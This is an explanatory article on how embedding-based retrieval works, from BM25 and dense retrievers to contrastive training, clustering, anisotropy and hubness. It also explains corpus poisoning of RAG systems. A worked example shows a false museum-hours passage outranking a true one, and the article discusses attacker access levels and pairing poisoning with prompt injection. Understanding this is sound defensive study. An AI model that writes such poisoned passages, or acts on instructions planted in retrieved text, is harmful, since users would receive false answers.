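# Embedding spaces, semantic clustering and the poisoning of retrieval systems

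## What does a retrieval system do with embeddings?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an embedding model, assigns to a piece of text. Many search engines and AI assistants find documents by comparing these lists. The model learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a computer can estimate relevance by using simple arithmetic to measure how close two lists are. Much of the current interest in this kind of search comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches a few passages from a corpus (the collection of texts the system searches) and a language model receives them as context before it answers.

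Anyone who can add text to the corpus can try to write a passage whose embedding is close to that of a chosen question. If this works, the system retrieves the passage when somebody asks that question. This attack is called corpus poisoning. The older kind of search that embeddings have partly replaced helps explain why it is possible.

### Search by matching words

Search systems used vectors long before they used neural networks. In *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*, Salton, Wong and Yang (1975) described each document as a list of weights, one for each index term, and treated the list as a point in a space with one dimension per term. Documents with similar terms then sit close together. The usual weighting schemes favour rare words, because a word that appears in every document doesn't help tell documents apart. Salton and colleagues reported that this weighting improved precision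 by about 14 percent on average over plain word counts.

The best-known scheme of this family is BM25. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the score of a document d for a query q as a sum over the words of the query:

BM25(q, d) = Σ log(N / df) × tf / (k · (1 − b + b · L) + tf)

N is the number of documents in the corpus, df the number of documents that contain the word, tf the number of times the word occurs in d, and L the length of d divided by the average length. The operator sets k and b; common values are 1.2 to 2 for k and 0.75 for b. The first factor is larger for rarer words, and the second grows with repetition but levels off. For example, if a word occurs in 10 of 1,000 documents, d is of average length, and k = 1.2, the first factor is 2 with logarithms to base 10. One occurrence of the word in d then adds 0.91 to the score, two add a total of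 1.25, and ten add a total of 1.79. The total stays below 2 however often the word occurs.

A document with none of the query's words scores 0, and the search engine never has to look at it. It works from an inverted index, a table that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. That makes word matching fast, and also blind to paraphrase. Consider two sentences:

> The physician cured her illness.
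>
> A doctor healed this woman's disease.

They mean the same and have no word in common, so with the first as the query, BM25 gives the second a score of 0. "The butcher cured her ham" shares three words with the query and does better. Jurafsky and Martin call this the vocabulary mismatch problem: the searcher has to guess which words the author of the answer happened to use. (Synonym lists soften the problem, but somebody has to write them.)

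### Vectors, norms and two measures of similarity

Embeddings get round this by giving up the link between coordinates and words. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers the list has. A word-count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them 0. An embedding is much shorter, and no single entry stands for a word. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a much-studied early system of this kind, DPR, whose vectors have 768 entries. Their own illustration is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a good embedding model should place near a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". (Training on pairs of questions and matching passages produces this effect.)

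Three formulas do all the work. For vectors a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and b = (b₁, …, bₙ):

Norm: |a| = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

Dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ

Cosine similarity: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A vector's norm is its length. When two vectors point in roughly the same direction, their dot product grows as they align more closely, but also as either gets longer. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, describes the dot product as biased by vector length. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for the same direction.

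Dot product and cosine similarity can rank passages differently. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the passages are (1, 0) and (3, 4). The dot products are 1 and 3, so the second passage ranks first. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, because the second passage has norm 5, so under cosine similarity the first passage ranks first. If every vector has length 1, the denominator in the cosine formula is 1, so both formulas give the same number for every passage and the rankings are identical.

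In fact the query's own length never affects the order, since it scales every passage's dot product by the same factor. The two measures can only disagree when the passages differ in norm. For vectors of length 1, ordinary straight-line distance gives the same order as well, because

|a − b|² = 2 − 2(a · b)

and a higher dot product therefore means a shorter distance. This is why people speak of a query's "nearest neighbours" whichever of the three measures their software computes.

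In 2020, retrieval with embeddings mostly beat word matching. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often the top 20 passages included one with the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the figure was 78.4% of questions for DPR and 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. The annotators who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words, which suits BM25.

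DPR's reported advantage over BM25 was probably somewhat overstated. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) largely confirmed the original claims but found that the original paper had under-reported BM25's performance. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) also cites evidence that ranking passages by a weighted sum of the two methods' scores usually works better than either method alone. So search by embedding has not made word matching obsolete, and a poisoned passage may have to score well on both.

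### From a pile of documents to an answer

A RAG pipeline does most of its work before anyone submits a query. The operator first cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. For DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Shi (2026), in the university lecture *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gives the usual chunk size as 200 to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), cut with a sliding window so that neighbouring chunks overlap. The search ranks each chunk by itself, without the rest of its document, so it treats a single paragraph added yesterday the same way as a paragraph from a long, carefully edited article.

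Next, the embedding model turns every chunk into a vector, and the operator stores the vectors in an index alongside the text. When a query arrives, the system only has to embed the query.

Feeding the query and a passage into one network together is more accurate than encoding them separately, because the network can compare every word of one with every word of the other. But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the system would then have to run the network over the entire corpus for each new query. Practical systems therefore encode queries and passages separately. Some add a second stage, in which a reranker processes the query together with each passage the first stage found and reorders the passages. Separate encoding matters for poisoning because it fixes a passage's position before the query exists, so someone with access to the embedding model can work out in advance where a draft passage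 will land.

Comparing one query with all 21 million DPR passages takes about 16 billion multiplications, 768 for each passage. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of them. One family of methods sorts the vectors into groups beforehand and searches only the groups nearest to the query. Another links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. Either can miss a passage that an exhaustive comparison would have found, but operators accept this for the speed. DPR used FAISS, an open-source library for such searches, which Jurafsky and Martin still give as their example in their 2026 draft.

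The search returns the k passages with the highest scores (top-k retrieval). Software pastes these into a prompt with the user's question, and a language model writes an answer. Basic RAG consists of only these steps. It is appealing because a language model's training data doesn't cover later events or a company's internal files, and its answers sometimes include made-up claims. Retrieved text helps with all of these problems, provided the text is good. Jurafsky and Martin describe RAG as giving the model "a set of trusted documents", and the benefit depends on whether the documents deserve that trust.

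### Three passages, then a fourth

A toy example with three dimensions shows where the trust can fail. Someone asks whether the town museum is open on Sundays, and the embedding model maps the question to (0.8, 0.6, 0). The corpus has three passages. All the vectors have length 1 (the fourth one below only up to rounding), so the dot product and the cosine agree.

| Passage | Vector | Score against the query |
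|---|---|---|
| A: the museum's Sunday opening hours | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| B: a visitor's guide to the museum | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| C: a recipe for rye bread | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A's score, for instance, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With k = 2, the system passes A and B to the language model, which presumably answers correctly.

Now somebody adds a fourth passage, which falsely claims that the museum has stopped opening on Sundays. Its vector is (0.784, 0.588, 0.199) and its score is 0.98, so the top two are now the new passage and A. The language model no longer receives B. It receives one true statement and one false one, and which of them it repeats is a separate matter from retrieval. A second false passage with a score above 0.96 would remove A too.

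The new passage only had to score higher than the second-ranked passage to enter the top two. Any score above 0.80 would have been enough, even one below A's.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a passage is true, who wrote it, or how long it has been in the corpus. The ranking uses only position, which reflects what a text is about and how it is worded. A false answer to a question can be just as on-topic as the true one. BM25 rankings don't depend on truth either. An operator can add a filter that admits only certain sources or dates, but that safeguard is separate from the similarity score.

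### What counts as corpus poisoning, and what the attacker has to work with

Two other attacks have similar names or similar effects. One is training-data poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples in the data from which a model learns. This damages the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and repairing them generally requires further training. Corpus poisoning doesn't change any model. The false museum passage takes effect as soon as the operator indexes it and keeps working until someone notices it and the operator deletes it. The same web page could end up in both a training set and a search index.

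Prompt injection means planting text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. The term describes what the text does once the model reads it, while corpus poisoning describes how the text reached the model. The museum passage is corpus poisoning but not prompt injection, because it contains a false claim and no instruction. If an assistant is summarising an email with an instruction hidden in it, that is only prompt injection, since no search took place. An attacker can combine the two by writing a passage that ranks well for a question and contains an instruction.

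An attacker's access to the embedding model also affects how precisely they can target a query. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, so they can calculate how each change of wording would move a passage and search systematically for wording that moves it towards the query. White-box access can be easy to get because many embedding models are public. Karpukhin and colleagues, for example, released DPR's trained models along with the code, so anyone who attacks a system that uses them unchanged has white-box access to its retriever.

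With API-only access, the attacker can send text to the model and get embeddings back, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. They can measure how close a draft's embedding is to the question's, but have to improve the draft by trial and error. With black-box access, they can't measure this and have to guess. An obvious guess is that a passage that repeats or closely paraphrases the question will have an embedding close to the question's.

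All three levels concern only the embedding model. The attacker also needs a way to get text into the corpus, and may or may not know what it already contains. Not knowing is less of a handicap than one might expect. An attacker who had never read passages A and B could still have aimed a false passage at the question about Sundays, but couldn't have been sure in advance what score it had to beat.

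## How does an embedding model learn to place similar texts close together?

Before training, the vectors an embedding model produces have nothing to do with meaning. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust its weights until the two texts in a pair lie closer to each other than to other texts. The choice of pairs determines which texts count as similar for that model, and therefore what a poisoned passage has to resemble to be retrieved.

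### Words that keep the same company

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, "physician" and "doctor" both appear near "patient" and "hospital", so a program can detect that they are related just by counting neighbouring words, without a dictionary.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google turned this idea into a fast training method called word2vec. In its best-known version, the program goes through a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector to raise its dot product with the vectors of nearby words and lower its dot product with those of a few randomly drawn words. (Word2vec keeps a separate set of vectors for words when they appear as neighbours.) Two words that often appear near the same words get nearly the same adjustments, so they end up with similar vectors.

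Word2vec gives every word exactly one vector, so "cured" has the same vector in "The physician cured her illness" as in "The butcher cured her ham". Averaging the word vectors in a sentence gives a rough vector for the sentence but ignores word order. Today's models still learn by pulling some vectors together and pushing others apart, but the vectors now represent whole texts.

### From a text to one vector

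EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model from Google, makes a good example because Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, set out the whole computation. For a piece of text it goes like this:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, and a table supplies a starting vector of 512 numbers for each one. At this point "cured" still has the same vector in both sentences.
2. The vectors pass through 24 transformer layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text, and computes the weights from the vectors themselves. "Cured" beside "ham" now gets a different vector from "cured" beside "illness".
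3. The model averages the token vectors into one. This step is called pooling.
4. A learned matrix converts the 512 numbers of the average into 768.
5. The model divides the result by its norm, so that every embedding has length 1.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and after the last layer their vectors are (4, 2), (2, 6) and (3, 4). Their average is (3, 4), which has norm 5. If we leave out the matrix in step 4, dividing by the norm gives the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A text of three hundred tokens also becomes one point, so a passage that covers two subjects gets one position for both.

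Some models use the vector of a single token instead of averaging. DPR used BERT, an earlier Google language model, and took the final vector of a special marker placed at the start of the text. Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding models append a marker to the end of the text and use its vector from the last layer (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*). They use the end marker because these models keep the left-to-right reading of the language model they started from. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the end marker can draw on the entire text. The search company Perplexity converted Qwen3 models to read in both directions, which improved performance on retrieval tasks by roughly one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*.

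### The contrastive loss

The loss, rather than any of these five steps, causes the model to place related texts close together. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a training example, and training changes the weights to make it smaller.

Most current embedding models use a version of a loss called InfoNCE. Each training example has a query, a passage that belongs to it (the positive) and a number of passages that don't (the negatives). Write s⁺ for the similarity between the query and the positive, and s₁, s₂, … for the similarities between the query and the negatives. The loss is

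L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … ) ]

where log is the natural logarithm. The fraction in square brackets lies between 0 and 1 and works as a probability: the model is taking a multiple-choice test in which it has to pick out the positive. The loss is near 0 when that probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts.

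Take a positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.6 and 0.2, and set τ to 0.1.

| Passage | Similarity s | exp(s/τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.879 |
| Nearer negative | 0.6 | 403 | 0.119 |
| Farther negative | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.002 |

The loss is −log 0.879, or about 0.13. If the positive and the nearer negative swapped places, the positive's probability would be 0.119 and the loss 2.13.

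The strength of each push is the slope of the loss with respect to that negative's similarity, which equals the negative's probability divided by τ. Here that is 1.19 for the nearer negative and 0.022 for the farther one, so training pushes the nearer negative away about 55 times as strongly. (The ratio is exp((0.6 − 0.2)/0.1), or e⁴.) The pull on the positive has strength 1.21, which equals the sum of the two pushes.

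The nearer negative gets a stronger push because moving it away reduces the loss more. Lowering its similarity from 0.6 to 0.4 would cut the loss from 0.129 to 0.021, while lowering the farther negative's similarity by the same 0.2 would cut the loss only to 0.127. With a temperature of 1, the push on the nearer negative would be only 1.5 times as strong as the push on the farther one.

A low temperature also allows a model that uses cosine similarity to give the positive a high probability. With τ = 1 and 100 negatives, the positive would get a probability of only 0.07 even if its similarity were the maximum of 1 and every negative's were the minimum of −1. Models that use plain dot products can avoid this limit by making their vectors longer. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give this as a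 reason to normalise, since a model whose vectors have no fixed length can make the probabilities arbitrarily sharp just by scaling them all up. Normalising is now common, but DPR was a good retriever without normalisation or a temperature, and in Karpukhin and colleagues' tests the dot product worked better than the cosine.

### Where the pairs and the negatives come from

DPR's training pairs came from question-answering datasets. Where a dataset had answers but no passages, Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to rank passages and paired each question with the highest-ranked one that contained the answer. A model trained on only 1,000 examples from Natural Questions retrieved better than BM25, and accuracy kept rising as more examples were added, up to the full set of about 59,000.

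Contriever, a retriever by Gautier Izacard and colleagues at Meta, was first trained without labelled questions. The training treats two random passages from the same document as a positive pair and passages from other documents as negatives. The model learns to recognise which passages come from the same document, which is a fair proxy for sharing a topic. This method works for any collection of documents.

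Recent models train on a huge number of easily obtained pairs and a smaller number of better ones. In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a first stage that pairs the titles of web pages with passages from them, using a corpus on the scale of billions. They report that this very simple technique still helps when the model starts out as a large language model. For a later stage, they had Google's Gemini model write search queries for web passages and rate them, then discarded the unrealistic ones. Zhang and colleagues went further and had a language model write about 150 million training pairs. For each document, they picked a type of person who might search for it and specified the query's type, length, difficulty and language. To get better pairs for a second stage, they selected about 12 million with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

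Negatives take almost no work to collect. The model trains on a batch of question-passage pairs at once, and each question can use the other questions' passages as negatives. DPR used batches of 128 questions. It compares every question with every passage in the batch, which gives 16,384 similarities, of which 128 belong to true pairs. Larger batches helped. The top five results included the answer for 51.1% of development questions when the model trained with 7 such negatives per question, and for 55.8% when it trained with 127.

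Most of these negatives are easy, though. The recipe for rye bread is far from a question about museum hours, and the worked example shows how little a distant negative contributes. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but aren't. Karpukhin and colleagues used passages that BM25 ranked high for the question but that did not contain the answer. Adding one per question raised the top-five figure from 55.8% to 65.8%, a much bigger gain than larger batches gave. Adding a second brought no further improvement. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) suggests that hard negatives help because they probably share the question's topic, so the model can only rank the positive above them by learning finer distinctions.

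BM25 finds passages that share words with the question. Developers can also use the embedding model itself to find passages that it wrongly places near the question. *Neural Passage Retrieval with Improved Negative Contrast* (2020) describes a method called ANCE, which draws its negatives from an index of the corpus that it rebuilds periodically during training. Lee and colleagues trained a first version of their model without hard negatives, retrieved the nearest passages for each query, and had Gemini score how well each passage fitted the query. The lowest-scoring of these passages made the best hard negatives.

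Some of these "negatives" may be good answers that nobody labelled. *RocketQA* (2020) points out that annotators are likely to miss relevant passages, and it uses a slower model that reads the question and passage together to filter such passages out of the hard negatives. Zhang and colleagues use a cruder rule for the other texts in a batch. They leave a text out of the loss if it scores more than 0.1 above the positive, assuming that a text scoring so high is probably relevant. If the positive scores 0.8, for example, a passage scoring 0.93 is left out.

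A small model can also learn directly from a large one. In its early stages, EmbeddingGemma 2 trains almost entirely by copying Gemini Embedding 2, a much larger Google model. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors for the same text. Contrastive training comes in the final stage, which Schechter Vera and colleagues tested on a benchmark of images, video and scanned documents. More copying left the score at 52.3, while about the same amount of computation used for the final stage raised it to 55.5.

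### Two encoders, or one with instructions

Questions are usually short requests for information, while passages are longer and made up of statements. To handle this difference, Karpukhin and colleagues built DPR from two separate BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages, and trained them with a loss that depended only on how well their outputs matched.

Most newer models use a single network and mark in the input whether a text is a query or a passage. EmbeddingGemma 2 puts a short label before each text. A search query's label contains the name of the task, and a passage's label contains its title or a note that it has none. The Qwen3 models take a written instruction, which the software attaches only to the query. Changing the instruction therefore changes only the query's vector, so an operator can use one index for several tasks. A poisoned passage also keeps the same vector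 whichever instruction the operator chooses.

Perplexity's developers say that the labels hurt search quality if an operator builds the index with one set and searches with another, and their own models don't use them.

Researchers also disagree about which negatives to use. Besides comparing questions with passages, the loss can treat two questions or two passages in a batch as negatives for each other. Lee and colleagues left these comparisons out because they made results worse on most tasks, a likely reason being that two questions in a batch can be about the same thing. Zhang and colleagues keep them, with their 0.1 rule as protection. Schechter Vera and colleagues restored them for EmbeddingGemma 2 to stop queries and passages from gathering in separate regions of the space. All three approaches have produced good models, so the choice is probably not decisive.

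### Why clusters form

Groups of texts on the same topic form during training even though the loss has no term for grouping by topic. The loss only compares a query with one positive and some negatives.

Wang and Isola explain a good part of this by splitting the loss into two goals. The first, alignment, is that the two texts of a positive pair should get nearly the same vector. They measure it by averaging |f(x) − f(y)|^α over positive pairs, where f(x) is the embedding of x and α is a positive constant, often 2. The second, uniformity, is that the vectors of all texts should spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1. They measure it by averaging exp(−t |f(x) − f(y)|²) over random pairs, for some constant t, and taking the logarithm. Lower values of both measures are better.

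A search model needs both alignment and uniformity. A model that gave every text the same vector would have perfect alignment but couldn't rank anything. The contrastive loss penalises this. With two negatives, all three similarities would be equal, so the positive would get a probability of 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10. A model that scattered texts at random would be uniform but equally useless for search.

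Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss pursues both. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) · E[ f(x) · f(y) ] + E[ log E[ exp( f(x) · f(x⁻) / τ ) ] ]

where E stands for an average, x and y are a positive pair, and x⁻ is a random text. The first term is as small as possible exactly when every positive pair coincides. If a perfectly uniform arrangement is possible, it makes the second term as small as possible. On a finite set of training data no model can achieve both perfectly, so training ends in a compromise.

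Clusters form because training pairs share texts. Suppose that three training questions about Sunday visits all have passage A as their positive, and training brings each of them to a cosine of at least 0.9 with A. No two of the questions can then have a cosine below 0.62, because 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, even though the loss never had to compare them with each other. A question may also have several positives, and each of those may have other questions, so chains of pairs keep texts on the same topic close together. Meanwhile, the pressure to spread out is strongest on unrelated texts that happen to lie close, which leaves space between the groups.

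An embedding model can also give sensible positions to texts outside its training data, including a passage that an attacker has just written. One set of weights computes every vector, so a change that moves questions about doctors towards passages about physicians also affects texts the model has never processed. Karpukhin and colleagues tested this by training DPR on Natural Questions alone and running it on two other question sets. The top 20 results included an answer for 69.9% of questions in one set and 86.3% in the other. These figures were 3 to 5 percentage points below the best model trained with those sets included, and about 15 points above BM25.

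Wang and Isola's theorem fits search models only loosely. It assumes that the two members of a pair are interchangeable, like two crops of the same photograph, but a question and its answer are not. It also describes the limit of infinitely many negatives, and the error shrinks slowly, as one over the square root of their number. In practice, many vectors often point in similar directions (anisotropy), and a few lie close to everything (hubness). Some developers add a second loss to counter this. EmbeddingGemma 2's final training stage penalises the squared dot product between different queries in a batch, and between different passages, which pushes the vectors of unrelated texts towards right angles to each other.

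### "Answers this question" and "means the same"

Consider again the question of whether the town museum is open on Sundays, and two candidates for its nearest neighbour:

> Can I visit the museum on a Sunday?
>
> Opening hours: Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5.

A text can match a question by rephrasing it or by answering it. Someone who wants to merge duplicate questions on a help page needs a model that places a question closest to its paraphrases, which the model can learn from pairs of paraphrases. Someone building a search engine needs a model trained on questions and their answers, so that it places a question closest to its answers. Zhang and colleagues define relevance relative to the instruction, so that one model can serve both purposes.

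An embedding model that does better than another at retrieval doesn't always do better at semantic textual similarity, a test of whether a model's scores agree with people's ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning. In results reported by Lee and colleagues, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct beat multilingual-e5-large-instruct on retrieval, 60.1 to 57.1, but lost to it on sentence similarity, 74.0 to 76.8.

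Neither kind of pair covers false answers, and this gap matters for poisoning. The false passage about the museum gives the sort of information the question asks for, so it looks far more like the positives in the training data than the negatives. DPR's rule would in principle count it as a negative, since it lacks the correct answer. But DPR's passages came from Wikipedia, which presumably has few confident false answers to the questions in the training set, so the model had few examples from which to learn to reject them. Rejecting the museum passage would also require the correct opening hours, and a model that encodes the passage by itself can draw only on what is stored in its weights.

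### Current models and how they compare

In 2020 a typical retriever was a fine-tuned BERT. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) sorts current multilingual models into BERT-style encoders and models derived from large language models. The best scores now mostly come from the second group. Developers of these models start with a network that has already learned a great deal about language and the world, then use contrastive training to turn it into an encoder.

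*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models. The original, *MTEB* (2022), covered 8 kinds of task and 112 languages, and no model came first in all of them. In *MMTEB* (2025), Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The ten kinds of task include retrieval, grouping texts by topic, sorting them into categories, matching sentences with their translations, and judging sentence similarity.

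*Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) lists the measure used for each kind of task. Retrieval uses nDCG@10, which gives a higher score for placing relevant passages in the top ten, especially near the top. Sentence similarity uses the correlation between the model's ranking of sentence pairs and the ranking from human ratings. The headline score is usually a plain average over all tasks. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains a second average, which first averages within each kind of task so that kinds with many datasets don't dominate.

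The table gives scores on the multilingual version of the benchmark, which has about 130 tasks. The scores come from the reports on the Qwen3 and Gemini models.

| Model | Year | Numbers per vector | Average | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 2024 | 3,072 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 71.7 |
| Gemini Embedding | 2025 | 3,072 | 68.3 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 2025 | 1,024 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 76.2 |
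| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 2025 | 4,096 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 81.1 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 2026 | 3,072 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 79.4 |

Gemini Embedding 2 is another model that improved on one kind of similarity but not the other. Its retrieval score is 2.3 points higher than its predecessor's, while its sentence-similarity score is the same. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, claim the best performance on the multilingual benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with the higher score that Zhang and colleagues had reported for Qwen3-Embedding-8B almost a year earlier, and the newer report leaves the Qwen3 models out of its comparison of text scores. Much of the work on Gemini Embedding 2 went into placing images, audio and video in the same space as text, so that a written query can retrieve a video clip. The table doesn't measure this. Adding other media may slightly lower text scores.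 *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports 67.9 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that also takes images, against 70.6 for the text-only model of that size.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* reports that Harrier, which has 27 billion parameters and produces vectors of 5,376 numbers, topped the multilingual leaderboard. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) claims first place for Nvidia's open models on RTEB, a retrieval-only benchmark, as of the end of November 2026. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) describes models of up to 9 billion parameters, released with their weights and also with their training data and code, which most large companies don't release. Four of the five rows in the table would have looked impressive in 2024. White-box access now extends to models close to the state of the art.

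Longer vectors can generally capture more distinctions but take more storage, so operators can shorten the vectors from several of these models. During training, developers apply the loss to the whole vector and to shorter portions of it, such as the first 128, 256 and 512 numbers, so that the most useful information collects at the front. EmbeddingGemma 2 scores 78.7 on code tasks with all 768 numbers, 76.2 with the first 256 and 71.4 with the first 128.

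Small differences on the leaderboard are somewhat suspect because a model can train on data that resembles the test. Lee and colleagues found that many training sets matching MTEB's test sets mostly improved results on those same test sets, so they left them out. For the same reason, Enevoldsen and colleagues dropped Natural Questions and MS MARCO, both popular training sets, from the newer English version of the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists how much of the benchmark is new to each model, which is 99% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 78% for Harrier. RTEB goes further by keeping some of its datasets private.

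None of MTEB's ten task types includes passages written specifically to be retrieved. A high score shows that a model ranks ordinary texts well, but measuring how easily an attacker can mislead it requires separate tests.

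## What shape does an embedding space have, and when does closeness fail to mean relevance?

An embedding model gives every passage a position, but it doesn't mark where one topic ends and another begins. A semantic cluster is a group of texts whose embeddings lie closer to one another than to the rest of the collection, usually because the texts share a topic. The clusters people find depend on the method they choose.

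### Finding clusters and scoring them

The best-known method is k-means. The user decides how many clusters to ask for (this k has nothing to do with the k in top-k retrieval), and the program does the rest:

1. It picks k starting points, for example k of the embeddings at random.
2. It assigns every embedding to the nearest of these points.
3. It moves each point to the centroid, or average, of the embeddings assigned to it.
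4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no embedding changes cluster.

No round can increase the sum of squared distances between the embeddings and their centroids, so the program always stops, though not always at the smallest possible sum.

An example embedding space has two dimensions and five passages. Two passages give the town museum's opening hours, at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Two give its ticket prices, at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The fifth is a recipe for rye bread, at (10, 1). If we ask for two clusters and start from the passages at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the recipe joins the ticket prices, which are nearer to it than the opening hours. The centroids move to (0, 1) and (6, 1), no passage changes cluster, and the clustering stops. If we start from (0, 0) and the recipe instead, all four museum passages end up together.

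The silhouette score is a common way to compare such results. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster and negative for one that is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score of the grouping is the average over all points.

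| Grouping | Sum of squared distances | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Hours / prices and recipe | 28 | 0.37 |
| Hours and prices / recipe | 20 | 0.43 |
| Hours / prices / recipe | 4 | 0.42 |

The silhouette is clearly lower for the bad grouping but nearly the same for the other two. The sum of squares doesn't help to choose between them either, since it reaches 0 when every passage has its own cluster. Whether opening hours and ticket prices are one topic or two depends on what the clusters are for. The grouping also depends on the method. Density-based clustering, for instance, forms clusters from crowded regions and leaves out isolated points, so the recipe might not belong to any cluster.

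These borders mostly don't affect top-k retrieval, because it compares the query with individual passages. The exception is approximate search that sorts the vectors into groups, commonly with k-means, because it can miss a close passage just across a border.

### Crowded directions and popular neighbours

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we represent them as vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes until one is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine between random directions therefore has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in 3 dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.018 in 3,072.

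Real models are often far from this. Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that in the last layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the vectors of two random words had an average cosine close to 1. Contrastive training spreads vectors out, but not always by much. Microsoft warns in the documentation for its E5 embedding models that cosines mostly fall between 0.7 and 1, and attributes this to a low training temperature.

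This crowding is called anisotropy, and it is usually measured as the average cosine between randomly drawn texts. For vectors of length 1, this average is almost equal to the squared norm of their centroid. If the vectors point evenly in all directions, they cancel out and the centroid is at 0. A component that all the vectors share is enough to cause anisotropy. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, but subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

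Anisotropy may do little harm to search rankings. If every passage vector contains the same extra component, every dot product with the query changes by the same amount, so the order stays the same. But anisotropy makes similarity scores hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.7 would be extraordinary between random directions in 768 dimensions, but in E5 it is very weak evidence of relevance. Anyone who uses a fixed cutoff for relevance therefore has to set it separately for each model.

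Scores can also bunch together within a topic. *FormBench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark built from patents on chemical formulations, measures the gap in cosine similarity between the passages ranked 1st and 100th. The gap averaged only 0.096 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for models with further training on the field. When scores are this close, a small change in wording can move a passage past dozens of others. A small gap alone doesn't prove that a model ranks badly, because the passages may still be in the right order.

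Hubness is about which passages turn up in the results. Count how often each passage x appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points, or in the top k for a set of queries. This count is the passage's k-occurrence, N(x). As *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains, if neighbourhoods are roughly mutual, the counts pile up symmetrically around k. Hubs are points with counts far above k, and they give the distribution a long right tail. The standard measure of that tail is skewness:

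skewness = average of ((N(x) − μ) / σ)³

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has skewness 0. At the other end are antihubs, which appear in nobody's list, and *GICDM* (2026) gives their share of all points as a second measure.

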